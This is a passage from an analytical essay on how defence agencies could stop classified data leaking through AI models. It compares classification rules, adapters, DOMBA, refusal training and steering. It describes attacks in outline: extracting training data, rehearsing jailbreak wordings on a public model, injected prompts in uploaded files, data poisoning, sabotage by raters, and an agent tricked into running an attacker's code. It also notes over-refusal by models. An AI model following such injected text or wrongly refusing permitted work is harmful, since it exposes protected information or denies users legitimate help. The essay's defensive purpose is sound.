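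His confidence about outward leaks seems reasonable. The trained copy stays on a sealed network, and its weights reach the commercial model only if somebody moves them. An agency could reduce the company's role further by training an open model itself. Emil Michael said the department wanted both open and proprietary models on its classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). The remaining outward risk comes largely from people. Under the 2025 contracts, the companies may receive test datasets and briefings on missions and threats, partly to inform how they develop their technology. OpenAI's February agreement also places its engineers with military commands. The Pentagon would have to manage those contacts even if it never trained a model on classified data.

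Sideways leaks differ because training itself creates the opportunity for them. Researchers have extracted training text from other models, so an agency can't assume that a secret in shared weights is safe. The January strategy adds to the pressure to combine data. It authorises the department's chief digital and AI office to direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. An office that refuses one of these requests must justify the refusal within seven days.

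### Marking the model like a document

The standard remedy is to treat the trained model as a document derived from everything in its training set. Officials already apply this rule, called derivative classification, to paper documents. ClearanceJobs' *What You Need to Know About Derivative Classification* (2020) gives the example of an employee who paraphrases secret charts for a presentation. The presentation is still secret, even though it copies none of the charts, and cannot be sent by ordinary email. Amaya and McDonald likewise regard AI models trained on sensitive data as restricted assets in their own right.

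For a model M with training set S, the rule can be written as

level(M) = the highest level of any document in S

compartments(M) = every compartment that appears on any document in S

Users may question a model only if they have clearance at or above its classification level and access to all of its compartments. Suppose an agency trains a model on secret fuel reports and on top secret files from two compartments, one naval and one for human sources. The model is top secret and carries both compartments. An officer with access to only the naval compartment may not use it, even to ask about fuel.

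Restricting a model to users who may read every document in its training set S restores non-interference, which a shared trained model otherwise violates. If two document stores look the same to such a user, they must contain the same S, so training gives the same distribution of weights in both cases. The guarantee holds however much the model has memorised, because the user was already entitled to read anything he could extract.

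Training on classified data does depend on accurate markings, and a large training set is likely to contain errors. Suppose one document in a thousand carries too low a marking and the errors are independent. A set of 10,000 documents then has a probability of 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99 per cent, of including at least one such document, so the model will almost certainly carry too low a marking as well. If someone finds the error, the agency must either restrict the whole model or train it again without the document. Over-classification also causes problems. If a harmless page is wrongly assigned to a compartment, a retrieval system withholds only that page from people outside the compartment, but a model trained on the page must be withheld from them entirely. The automated classification pilot that Lawrence describes would therefore matter even more to an agency that trains on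 its files.

The rule can also be too lenient because it doesn't account for classification by compilation. TRACLM's developers thought their model was very unlikely to produce more highly classified content, but they identified compilation as a risk for all language models and asked other researchers to measure it.

Officials might be tempted to relax the rule where it excludes too many people. Under the practice that ClearanceJobs describes, a derived product keeps its marking until security officials decide otherwise. An agency could therefore lower a trained model's marking after testers failed to extract a secret from it. It would then give up the guarantee and have to assume that no later attacker will do better than the testers.

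### Counting the models

An agency that obeys the rule and still wants to give everyone the best model their rights allow will need a great many models. Consider compartments A, B and C, with users who may have access to any of them in any combination. The possible sets are A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC, so the agency needs seven models. In general, each of n independent compartments is either in a user's set or outside it, which gives 2^n combinations. One of these is the empty set, and people who have access to no compartment can use the ordinary model. The remaining number is

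2^n − 1

Ten compartments require 1,023 models and twenty require 1,048,575. *SecureLLM* (2024) accepts that this arrangement would guarantee security and rejects it as impractical.

The amount of training grows even faster than the number of models. Each compartment belongs to 512 of the 1,023 combinations, so each document in it must be trained on 512 times. If the compartments are of equal size, all the models together need 512 times as much training as one model covering all ten compartments. Removing a single mislabelled document from the weights would mean retraining 512 models. And since the strategy calls for new commercial models to reach the force within 30 days of their public release, the agency would have to train about 34 models a day each time it adopted a new one. Running the models is also expensive, because each one in active use occupies scarce chips.

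These numbers are upper limits. Nobody needs a model for a combination that no user holds, and an agency with 200 analysts can never need more than 200 models. Nested restrictions also reduce the count. Anyone with top secret clearance may hold secret and confidential clearance as well, so three levels alone call for three models rather than seven. But need-to-know rules often make access narrower than a compartment, which raises the number again. Adapters, small sets of extra weights that an agency can attach or leave off, would be a cheaper way to cover the combinations, though they have their own difficulties.

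With ordinary fine-tuning, an agency would have to settle for fewer models. It could train one on everything and reserve it for people with access to all the compartments. That model could connect a shipping report in one compartment with a missile report in another, which is much of the reason to train on classified data. But hardly anyone could use it. If half of the agency's analysts had access to each of ten compartments, and access to each was independent of access to the others, about one analyst in a thousand would qualify. Those few could pass useful findings to colleagues, but each answer would carry all ten restrictions until an official reviewed it. The weights would also be especially valuable to a thief or a disloyal insider, because the model would have been trained on every compartment.

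Training one model per compartment requires only ten models, and everyone with access to a compartment can use its model. But no model connects information across compartments. As *SecureLLM* points out, a question that needs both A and B cannot be answered from either alone. A user with access to both could ask each model and combine the replies himself, but only if he realises that the answer requires both. The resulting loss was also measurable in the Reddit experiments, where users with access to several domains got significantly better output from a system that drew on several at once than from one that picked a single domain's model.

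Training a separate model for each mission is probably the most workable of these arrangements. A team watching the Persian Gulf might have a model trained on a naval compartment, a regional one and a third for intercepted communications. The model could make the connections the team needs, and the agency would need only as many models as it has missions. But everyone who uses the model must have access to all three compartments. If each compartment independently admitted half of the staff, only one person in eight would qualify, and commanders would be tempted to grant the others access they don't otherwise need. The arrangement would also adapt slowly to events, because a new crisis may require a combination of compartments that no model has been trained on, and the old model keeps its markings when the team moves on. This is hard to reconcile with the June memorandum, which calls for customised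 AI to serve multiple missions where possible and orders exchanges of data and models across separate secure networks.

The agency could instead train only on documents that every team member may already read. Nobody would need extra access, and the model could still learn the mission's vocabulary and routines. But the training set would shrink whenever someone with narrower access rights joined, and the most sensitive reports would usually be removed first.

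## The case for building access rights into the model

An agency that trains on classified data must either keep many models or reserve a few for the small number of people cleared for everything in them. Some researchers instead want one system that learns from every compartment and gives each user only what that user may see. A naval officer and an officer who handles human sources could then ask the same assistant the same question and get different answers.

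Researchers use the term "access control" for two kinds of design that offer very different guarantees. Some divide the system into parts, train each part on one body of documents, and run only the parts that match the user's rights, so the restricted information is missing from the computation. Others train a single set of weights on everything and teach the model when to withhold information. The restricted information is then present whoever is asking, and its protection depends on the model's learned behaviour.

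### One adapter for each compartment

The usual way to make an adapter, a small attachable set of extra weights, is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of a language model multiplies its input x by a large matrix of weights W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

output = Wx + BAx

Training changes only A and B. If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 64 (the width of the thin matrices) adds about half a million. An agency can therefore store many adapters beside one base model.

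*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) builds an access control system on this idea. It sorts documents by access category and trains one adapter on each group. When a user asks a question, a small search model ranks the adapters by relevance, software removes those the user may not use, and the highest-ranked remaining adapter is added to the base model. In the paper's example, a cardiologist and a hospital finance employee both ask what the average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist's answer draws on patient records, and the finance employee's draws on payroll and supply spending.

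The researchers tested the system on four open models of about 7 billion weights, using pages from 21 websites and treating each website as a compartment. Each model had to complete a page from its first half. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so 1 means perfect recall. When the system could use every adapter, perplexity was between 1.9 and 4.2. When it could not use the adapter for the page's own website, perplexity rose to between 15.2 and 68.0. When they attached the correct adapter by hand, one model reached 1.4, which is close to reciting the page, so an adapter evidently needs as much protection as the files it was trained on.

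This kind of separation can satisfy non-interference, the condition that documents a user is not allowed to read have no effect on what the user sees. Suppose an analyst has rights to compartments 1 and 3. Her answers depend on the base weights, which the company fixed beforehand, and on two adapters, each trained only on its own compartment. Changing every document in compartment 2 would not change the distribution of her answers. Even trick questions cannot extract information from compartment 2, because none of it enters the computation.

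AdapterSwap does not quite meet the condition. It fits its search model to samples from all the compartments, so the documents in compartment 2 can affect whether the analyst gets adapter 1 or adapter 3. The effect is probably tiny, and an agency could remove it with little computation by fitting the search model only to compartments the user may read.

Adapters also make errors easier to correct. If an agency discovers a mislabelled document, it has to retrain only one adapter instead of hundreds of models. Fleshman and colleagues put the saving at up to 80 times compared with fine-tuning on the whole collection again. With ten compartments, the agency needs ten adapters instead of 1,023 models. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained for, so adopting a new commercial model every month would mean training ten adapters a month, which seems manageable.

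Bargav Jayaraman and colleagues proposed Permissioned LLMs, which follows the same principle, in 2025. It groups records that require the same credentials into domains and adapts the model separately for each domain, according to *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025). In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method and tested their version on two public sets of multiple-choice questions. Users with the right permission got answers that were 2.5 to 12 percentage points less accurate than those of a single model fine-tuned on all the data.

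Li and colleagues also found that their version still answered many questions correctly for users without the right permission, which they count as leakage. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the unmodified models already answered 28 to 62 per cent of these questions correctly, and withholding an adapter cannot remove what the base model already contained. A fair test of leakage would ask about facts that appear only in the restricted documents.

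### When a user has access to two compartments

The saving from 1,023 models to ten adapters depends on attaching several adapters at once. For a user with two compartments, each layer would compute

output = Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

Each adapter was trained separately to correct the base model. When both are attached, a layer receives inputs that neither adapter was trained on, and the mismatch with the training inputs can grow from one layer to the next.

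Fleshman and colleagues tested a system that combines the two highest-ranked adapters. The correct adapter was one of the two in 82 to 88 per cent of cases, but perplexity rose to 14.4 for the best of the four models and 588 for the worst. Three of the four did worse than when the correct adapter was withheld. The test was somewhat unfair to combinations, because each page came from one website and a second adapter could only hurt performance. The researchers cite earlier work in which combining adapters helped with unfamiliar subjects. They did not test questions that need facts from two compartments, the kind that matters most to an intelligence agency.

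In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) later found the same weakness when they trained adapters for four specialist subjects. The model predicted text worse in every subject with all four adapters attached than with only one.

An agency could train a joint adapter for each pair of compartments that its staff often need together. The adapter would learn from both sets of documents and could pick up connections between them. But the agency would have to train and maintain each joint adapter, and covering every combination would again require 1,023 adapters. AC-LoRA, a 2025 system by Lara Lazier and colleagues, also assigns adapters to permissions. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* that this general approach takes a lot of compute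 to train and scales poorly when permissions change.

### Building the divisions in from the start

Roland and colleagues, several of whom work at AE Studio or Anthropic, avoid the problem by dividing the model during its original training. Each layer has a large shared core and several small modules, one for each restricted subject. The core and the virology module together process each batch of training text about virology, and the virology module always receives the resulting update. The operator switches that module off for users without rights to virology.

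They compared this method, GRAM, with the expensive alternative of training a separate model for each set of rights. Their score is the share of normal training that an ordinary model would need to predict a subject equally well. In an experiment with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, against 0.96 for separate models. On one topic it was meant to lose, it scored 0.61 against 0.65. Scores for lost topics stay well above zero because much of any story is ordinary English. Results were similar for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, in models of up to 5 billion weights. Unlike the adapters, the modules worked equally well alone and together.

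GRAM also works better than separate models when labels are missing, which matters to a government with a large backlog of unmarked documents. When only half the training text had labels, separate models scored 0.85 on subjects they were supposed to lack, compared with 0.60 for GRAM, because the unlabelled specialist text had gone into their general training. Roland and colleagues suggest that once a GRAM module has begun to specialise in virology, updates from unlabelled virology text tend to collect in it too.

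GRAM has a serious weakness when it comes to protecting secrets, though. In the main experiment, half of the batches of restricted text also updated the shared core, so the model's weights still depend on the restricted documents after a module is switched off. A trace of virology in the core may be harmless if the aim is to stop an amateur from making a weapon, but an adversary may need only a trace of an agent's name. The experiments measured knowledge of whole subjects and did not test whether a particular sentence remained in the model. The company would also have to build in the modules during pretraining, with the restricted text available, and pretraining is already over when an agency buys a finished model.

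*FlexOlmo* (2025) combines expert modules trained separately on different datasets. An operator can leave out an expert whose data a user has no right to see. Separate training avoids the shared updates in GRAM, so the argument for non-interference applies again, as long as the mechanism that combines the experts also does not depend on the excluded data.

### DOMBA's cautious average

*DOMBA* lets models trained on documents a user isn't allowed to read contribute to that user's answers, but limits how much those documents can affect each word. It divides the compartments between two models. A secret should appear in the training data of only one of them, so a word is suspicious if one model gives it a high probability and the other a very low one. The system combines the two sets of probabilities so that a very low probability from either model is enough to block the word.

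Let p₁(t) and p₂(t) be the probabilities that the two models give to a possible next word t. DOMBA first divides each by g₁ or g₂, the typical probability of a word in that model at that point (the geometric mean over the whole vocabulary):

r₁(t) = p₁(t) / g₁ and r₂(t) = p₂(t) / g₂

It then gives each word a score f(r₁(t), r₂(t)) and rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. The function f must be an average that is "min-bounded", which means that for some constant λ

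f(x, y) ≤ λ · min(x, y)

for all positive x and y. The minimum itself qualifies, with λ = 1. So does the harmonic mean, 2xy/(x + y), with λ = 2. The ordinary average does not, because one very large number can pull it up however small the other is.

Suppose the models are completing the sentence "The ship will sail from". "Kestrel" is the secret code name of a base and appears only in the first model's documents. "Harbour" is an ordinary word, and the typical probability in both models is one in a million.

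| Next word | p₁ | p₂ | r₁ | r₂ | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | 0.5 | 0.000002 | 500,000 | 2 | 2 |
| harbour | 0.2 | 0.3 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |

Taking the minimum makes "harbour" 100,000 times as likely as "Kestrel", whereas the ordinary average would give both words scores of about 250,000, so the code name would come out about as often as "harbour". When the user has access to the compartment, the system uses a version of the second model fine-tuned on the compartment's data, so both models favour "Kestrel" and the system can output it.

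The experiments used a 2018 OpenAI model with 117 million weights, because a newer one might already have been trained on the test material. The data were 10,829 recipes in ten classes and 22,742 reviews of 50 films, with each class or film treated as an access level. On permitted recipes, DOMBA had a perplexity of 16.9 (lower is better), compared with 15.6 for an unprotected model trained on everything and 27.9 for separate models. An attack designed to distinguish secret ingredients and actors' names from decoys scored 0.54 against DOMBA on the recipes and 0.62 on the films, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The same attack scored above 0.8 against the unprotected model.

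DOMBA keeps most of the benefit of pooling the data and removes most of the leakage. It does not achieve non-interference, because the hidden documents still influence one of the two models. Its mathematical guarantee limits how far the combined system's probability for a word can exceed the lower of the two models' probabilities, so it offers no protection if both models have learned the secret.

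An intelligence agency would find it difficult to split its documents into two groups that share no secrets. A single operation may appear in naval, signals and human-source files, and one stray reference to its code name in the wrong group would disable the veto for that name. The researchers expect that most organisations can make such a split, but they leave this for others to check. They also did not test users with several access rights, and the method requires running two models for every answer.

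### Teaching one model to refuse

The alternative to dividing the system is to train one model on all the material and teach it which users may have which information. *SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version, SudoLM, named after the command that gives a computer user an administrator's powers. Authorised users have a secret key of ten random tokens (words or fragments of words), which goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. The model is trained on pairs of replies to the same restricted question, one detailed and one a refusal. Training makes the detailed reply more probable when the key is present and the refusal more probable when it is absent. Technically the key is a backdoor, a hidden trigger of the kind that attackers sometimes plant in models.

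Liu and colleagues tested SudoLM on Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights. In one test the restricted knowledge was medicine, and the Llama 3 version correctly chose whether to answer or refuse 99.8 per cent of the time. In a harder test, the model first memorised profiles of 200 invented authors and then had to protect 20 of them. The Llama 3 version was right 94.8 per cent of the time, but a model that answered every question would have scored 90.9. The medical version lost little general usefulness, scoring 63.9 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 64.3 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same material.

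The model also refused restricted questions when testers tried random wrong keys, but guessing is about the easiest attack to resist, because ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow roughly 10⁴⁵ keys. A stolen key is a more realistic danger, and an agency can't easily replace it because the key is fixed during training. SudoLM also has only two levels of access, far too few for a system of compartments. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) combines keys with adapters to allow more levels. Each adapter applies a different policy, such as disclosing everything or masking personal details, and a token unlocks the sensitive knowledge.

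Li and colleagues tried to teach a model finer distinctions. Before it answers, their model must write a short record of the permission the question requires, the permissions the user has and whether they match. The training examples include users with the right permission, users with a different one and users with none. The examples of users with a different permission matter most for sideways leaks, because an official who asks a forbidden question usually has legitimate access to something else.

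Li and colleagues' rebuilt version of SudoLM answered 79 to 100 per cent of the questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that it should have refused to answer for this group, depending on the base model, even without adversarial wording. Their method answered at most 0.14 per cent. The comparison disadvantages SudoLM, which was designed for users who either have the key or don't, but it shows that success at two access levels reveals little about performance at many.

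They then reworded the questions in several adversarial ways, using persuasion, changes of style and automated search. Models using the new method leaked in less than 0.3 per cent of cases when the user had the wrong permission. When the user had no permission at all, the smallest model leaked in up to 9.1 per cent of cases. For authorised users, accuracy hardly changed compared with ordinary fine-tuning when the models carried out commands on a phone, but it fell by 3 to 10 percentage points on MMLU.

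Ordinary software could produce most of this authorisation record. The user's permissions come from an outside identity system, and one line of code can check without error whether one set of permissions contains another. It is harder to work out which compartment a question concerns when the answer is in the weights and has no label. The built-in approach did better at this step. When Li and colleagues used a separate small classifier for it instead, authorised users' accuracy on MMLU was 3 to 10 percentage points lower than with the authorisation record. The classifier was based on a model from 2019, so a modern one might close the gap.

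### Steering the model's internal activity

Two methods from 2026, by overlapping teams at the University of Science and Technology of China, intervene while the model is running, without changing its weights. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers called activations. Both teams noticed that the same question produces activations in different regions when the instructions specify different permissions. If the activations move toward the wrong region, software can shift them back.

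Zhang and colleagues run sample questions for each permission and average the resulting activations, which gives an "anchor" for each permission. During use, they measure how far the current activations h are from the anchor for the user's permission. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the software changes the activations to

h′ = h + α(cₚ − h) − β Σⱼ(cⱼ − h)

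where cₚ is the anchor for the user's permission and the sum covers the permissions the user lacks. With their settings, α = 0.6 and β = 0.02, this moves the activations most of the way towards the permitted anchor and slightly away from the others.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on 11,000 invented business questions for five departments. Restricted terms appeared at a rate of 0.5 to 0.9 per cent, compared with 1.8 to 3.3 per cent when the access rules were only written into the instructions. When users impersonated someone with more authority, 8 to 10 per cent of the attempts succeeded, down from about 29 per cent. Answers took 10 to 25 per cent longer than with no access rules. Two of the models handled permitted requests about as well as before, but the third did noticeably worse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may struggle when permissions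 overlap or an answer combines material from several areas, and both are common in intelligence work. They also tested only single questions, and a patient user can spread a request over a long conversation.

In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train the correction instead of calculating it from averages. They found that in one model, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80 per cent of the variation between permissions, so their method adjusts only a small set of directions and should disturb the rest of the answer less. They tested it on medical, financial, logistics and personnel records from an artificial hospital system, with four levels of access for each role. The better version of the method leaked restricted details in none of the test cases on Llama 3.1 and in 2.5 per cent on Qwen2.5. With written rules alone, Llama leaked them in 9 per cent of cases and Qwen in 42 per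 cent. Permitted answers were about as good as with written rules on Llama and much better on Qwen.

In this experiment, the restricted details were in the model's context. A retrieval system that checks access rights first would not have supplied them, so for many uses the method should be compared with a leakage rate of zero, not 42 per cent. The method is more useful when a document reaches the model because it was mislabelled, or when software cannot easily remove the restricted part.

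Under adversarial instructions, the leakage rate on Llama was 1 per cent, which is low for an experiment but not for an agency. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, a user who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an agency could block a user who keeps trying. But a determined insider needs only one answer, and an average over test questions is a poor guide to the worst case.

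### How reliably models follow access rules

Klisura and colleagues tested whether models can apply access rules when every case has a clear correct decision. They took two public collections of questions about databases and created four roles for each database, ranging from full access to access to only a few harmless tables. A model had to turn a question into a database query if the user's role allowed it, and refuse otherwise. Ordinary software determined the correct decision for each of roughly 55,000 cases.

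The researchers put the rules in the instructions for four models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama and Mistral. They scored refusals on a scale where 1 means the model refused every forbidden request and no others. Without worked examples, the scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.83 on the simpler collection and from 0.55 to 0.76 on the harder one. Scores improved when one model wrote the query and a second checked it against the rules, with all four pairs reaching about 0.87 or 0.88 on the simpler collection and 0.82 to 0.85 on the harder one.

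Fine-tuning gave the best result, but it did not transfer well. A Mistral model trained on the simpler collection scored 0.93 on that collection but 0.66 on the harder one, where it allowed about a fifth of the forbidden requests. All the approaches got worse as the policies grew longer. The two-step system fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones, and the fine-tuned model fell from 0.77 to 0.55. Policies for classified information, with their levels, compartments, caveats and exceptions, are likely to be long.

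These were small or inexpensive models, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do much better. Still, the software that produced the answer key made the same decisions without error. An agency can use such software directly wherever access rights are attached to identifiable records. Klisura and colleagues conclude that models need both external checks and some awareness of permissions.

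Models can also fail by refusing legitimate requests. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), models that both judged access and wrote the answer were 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than models that only judged it. Many of the extra errors were wrongful refusals. An analyst who is wrongly refused several times a day may look for another tool.

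### Why a refusal leaves the secret in place

A model trained to refuse has the same weights for every user, and it fails non-interference for the same reason as any other model trained on all the documents. Refusal training makes some answers very unlikely, but it doesn't delete the information that would produce them. The model may refuse an analyst's question about a hidden report, but the report may still affect its answers to his other questions, and even a perfect score on a test of refusals would not rule that out.

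Refusals can also leak information. In the test with invented authors, SudoLM refuses questions about the 20 protected authors and answers questions about the rest, so an unauthorised user who asks about every author learns which ones are protected. If the protected names were an agency's human sources, their identities could be the most damaging information in the system. The agency could make the model refuse questions about everyone, but the model would then be much less useful.

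The difference also matters if someone steals the weights. Roland and colleagues note that refusal training leaves the underlying capability intact and that adversaries can draw it out, for instance through further fine-tuning. Someone who steals a model trained to refuse therefore gets everything it was trained on, whereas stealing the base model and one adapter exposes only one of the agency's compartments. Steering gives no protection against theft, because it is a separate step that the thief can leave out.

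### The defenders' reply

Supporters of learned methods can answer that they never claimed to meet the standard this criticism sets. Sun and colleagues state that their method offers no formal guarantee and present it as a way to strengthen existing access controls, not replace them. An agency could filter documents by the user's rights, attach only the permitted adapters, and then use a model that has also been trained to withhold information the user has no right to see. This extra step may slightly reduce accuracy and speed, but it leaves the other protections in place.

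Access rights built into the model are most useful if they fail for different reasons from the other layers of protection. A filter relies on labels, so it will release a report filed under the wrong one. A model trained to recognise the names of human sources might still withhold them, because it responds to the report's content. It might also detect when permitted facts add up to something more sensitive, which a label on a single document can't show. None of the experiments tested either situation, and Zhang and colleagues list combining material from several areas as one of their method's likely weaknesses.

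The reply is less convincing when an agency uses a learned refusal to justify training one shared model on every compartment. The refusal is then the only thing stopping an ordinary user from extracting secrets that the agency could have left out of the weights, so it is no longer an additional layer. Per-compartment adapters avoid this problem, but no one has yet shown that they work for an analyst who is cleared for several compartments and needs to connect information across them. On present evidence, the safest arrangement for that analyst is to use an adapter for one compartment at a time, with permission-checked retrieval supplying documents from the others.

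## The case for keeping government systems off commercial models

Retrieval, classified training and adapters all start from a model that somebody else built, usually a commercial one, and try to control what the government adds to it. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal object to that starting point. Khlaaf is a safety engineer who once worked for OpenAI. They conclude that governments may have to insulate military AI systems and personal data from commercial models. A narrower version of this view would keep out only particular companies until somebody has tested their models.

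### From personal data to separate systems

The case starts with training data, which AI companies scrape from the public web or buy from data brokers. Much of it describes private people and what they do. Companies collect it to place advertisements or answer searches, but an intelligence service can use the same facts to find and follow someone. Khlaaf and colleagues give the example of people who connected a face recognition service to a language model, which then inferred strangers' names and jobs. They also see a gap in the law, because a 2024 executive order limits transfers of Americans' bulk personal data to countries of concern but does not cover models trained on that data. Khlaaf repeated in June 2026 that such training data helps states monitor people, in a comment that the AI Now Institute lists among its press coverage.

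This premise is mainly about privacy and espionage. It concerns government secrets only where companies have trained models on sensitive records that ended up on the public web. If the Pentagon stopped using all commercial models, the personal data would still be in them, and a foreign intelligence service could buy or scrape much of it directly. The paper doesn't measure how much a trained model adds to what the service could get that way.

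The second premise is that nobody can reliably stop a model from revealing its training data. An attacker can recover some of it by asking the model questions, without access to the weights. Developers have tried to remove individual records from finished models, which is called unlearning, but Khlaaf and colleagues cite research in which the removal itself allowed an attacker to reconstruct the deleted record. The title of that research indicates that it dealt with simple models, so the result may not apply to large language models. This premise does concern leakage, but it applies to any model trained on sensitive data, whoever built it, so it is more an argument against such training than against commercial suppliers.

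The case against a shared base model rests mostly on a third premise, that an adversary can use the public version to study the restricted one. For example, an officer might want to get forbidden information out of a military assistant that logs every failed attempt. He could subscribe to the public version at home, try hundreds of wordings until one makes the model ignore its instructions, and then use only that wording on the military network. A foreign intelligence service could find a wording the same way and hide it in a document that an analyst is likely to upload, although it would still need a way to get the answer out of a sealed network.

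Information can leak both outward and sideways this way, but the officer's practice gains him nothing if software has kept the forbidden files out of both the model's weights and its context. The danger is much greater if the model was trained on several compartments and taught to refuse requests for restricted information.

Khlaaf and colleagues support the premise with research on attacks that transfer from one model to another, and they write that it is always possible to construct attacks that work across all existing foundation models. If so, their remedy offers less protection than it appears to, because an adversary could develop an attack on ChatGPT and then use it against a government model that shares nothing with ChatGPT. A separate model improves security only to the extent that attacks transfer better between closely related models than between unrelated ones, and the paper does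 not compare the two.

Their last security argument is that commercial models are vulnerable to tampering. Anyone who can put text on the web can try to poison a model's training data, and a worker hired to rate a model's answers could deliberately teach it to fail. Military buyers normally require traceability, a record of everything that went into a system and everyone who handled it, and Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial models lack it. The main risk is sabotage, such as a model that misidentifies a target, but tampering can also cause leaks. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, warn that the lack of separation between commercial and military models can give outsiders access to data and weights. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute published a demonstration in which an AI agent, asked to check open-source code for security holes, could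 run an attacker's code on the user's machine. An agent that did this on a government network might expose any files it could reach.

The paper's conclusion is more cautious than its premises. It proposes that governments assess whether they can build a military-only model without commercial sources, and whether that model would be more accurate and protect intelligence better. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that such a model would still make errors and could reveal training data through its answers. The AI Now Institute's summary of the paper is firmer, stating that separate military systems "will be necessary". Myers West has since said, in remarks the institute reproduced, that mixing personal data from the open web with military applications is too risky.

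AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* goes further than separating government systems from commercial models, finding strong support for a moratorium on military uses of AI until there is rigorous evidence that they are safe. That position rests largely on concerns about accuracy and accountability. Khlaaf has argued that the real problem with language models in targeting is that they make things up, and a government could build an entirely separate model with the same fault.

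### What a separate model would require

To meet the paper's standard, a government would need training data of known origin, vetted people to prepare the data and rate the model's answers, and computers to train and run the model. It would have to repeat much of this work whenever commercial models moved ahead. The data may be the hardest part, because a model trained only on vetted text would probably have the same gaps in its knowledge as the one Min and colleagues trained only on low-risk text.

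Several governments have built or commissioned their own models, mostly for civilian use. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, trained Falcon 180B from scratch in 2023. Training took about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million at an assumed $2 an hour, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. The model performed between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had already been out for six months. Falcon shares no weights with a commercial model, but the institute rented the computers from Amazon and took most of the training text from the public web, as commercial developers do. Someone who poisoned web pages could therefore affect both Falcon and commercial models.

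Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre came closer to the standard with Apertus, which they released in September 2025. They trained it on a public supercomputer, documented the training data and filtered out some personal information. The training data still includes text from the public web, and the developers published the model's weights, so an adversary can study Apertus more closely than ChatGPT, whose weights are secret. A military that didn't want adversaries to have access to a close relative of its own model would have to keep its weights secret from the start.

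Other governments have started from commercial models. Singapore's national AI programme trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch, then based later versions on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese researchers, some at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, built ChatBIT, a military intelligence assistant, on Llama. The US Army's TRACLM also started from open models. This approach lets a government keep its data and computers away from the company, which removes one route for outward leaks. But the government's model still shares almost everything else with the public model, which anyone can download and practise attacks on with no company watching.

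Governments outside the United States have another reason to pay for separate systems. They may worry about depending on a foreign supplier even if nothing ever leaks. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* points out that Anthropic could go to a US court when the Pentagon put pressure on it, but a foreign military that depends on a US company has no such recourse.

### Why the Pentagon prefers commercial suppliers

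The Pentagon's main objection to having its own model would be that the model would fall behind. Emil Michael told reporters in September that, regardless of who was right in the dispute with Anthropic, relying on Claude alone had been a mistake because the department might have been left with a model that "hadn't kept up with the frontier". He added, "every month this industry changes — maybe every week". A single government-built model would carry the same risk. Using several suppliers also lets the department match models to tasks. Vincent reports that, according to Michael, people who use Palantir's Maven system for military operations preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both.

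An official also told Vincent that the department wants to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on one company. A government that owned its model would avoid this too, but it could not easily replace a model that turned out badly. The department could leave Claude within months because competing products were ready.

US forces also already use commercial models in combat. *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026) reports a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, that a government version of Grok helped US forces use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran war. The government submitted the statement to help protect an xAI data centre from a pollution lawsuit, so Stanley had reason to stress the model's value, and the number of targets doesn't show how well they were chosen. Still, if a commercial model does make forces this fast,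 commanders will not readily switch to a slower one. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) supports the June presidential memorandum for the sake of speed. The memorandum commits the government to giving national security staff the most capable models "without delay", and Ondrejka describes the military aim as seeing, deciding and acting faster than an adversary can respond.

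Getting enough chips and staff is a further obstacle. In May, intelligence agencies were short of chips even to run the newest ChatGPT, and they would need far more to train a comparable model from scratch. The government would also have to compete with AI companies for researchers and get them security clearances.

A separate model could even make some leaks more likely. If the government's model were worse, officials who already work faster with Claude at home would be more tempted to use the commercial product. Separation wouldn't make people more careful either. Michael Aaron Cody warns in *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026) that staff who use a convenient chat tool every day will gradually become careless about what they enter. He blames corporate AI, but a convenient government model would have the same effect. Attackers can practise on a public model, but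 outside researchers can also find flaws in it for the company to fix, and far fewer people would look for flaws in a secret model.

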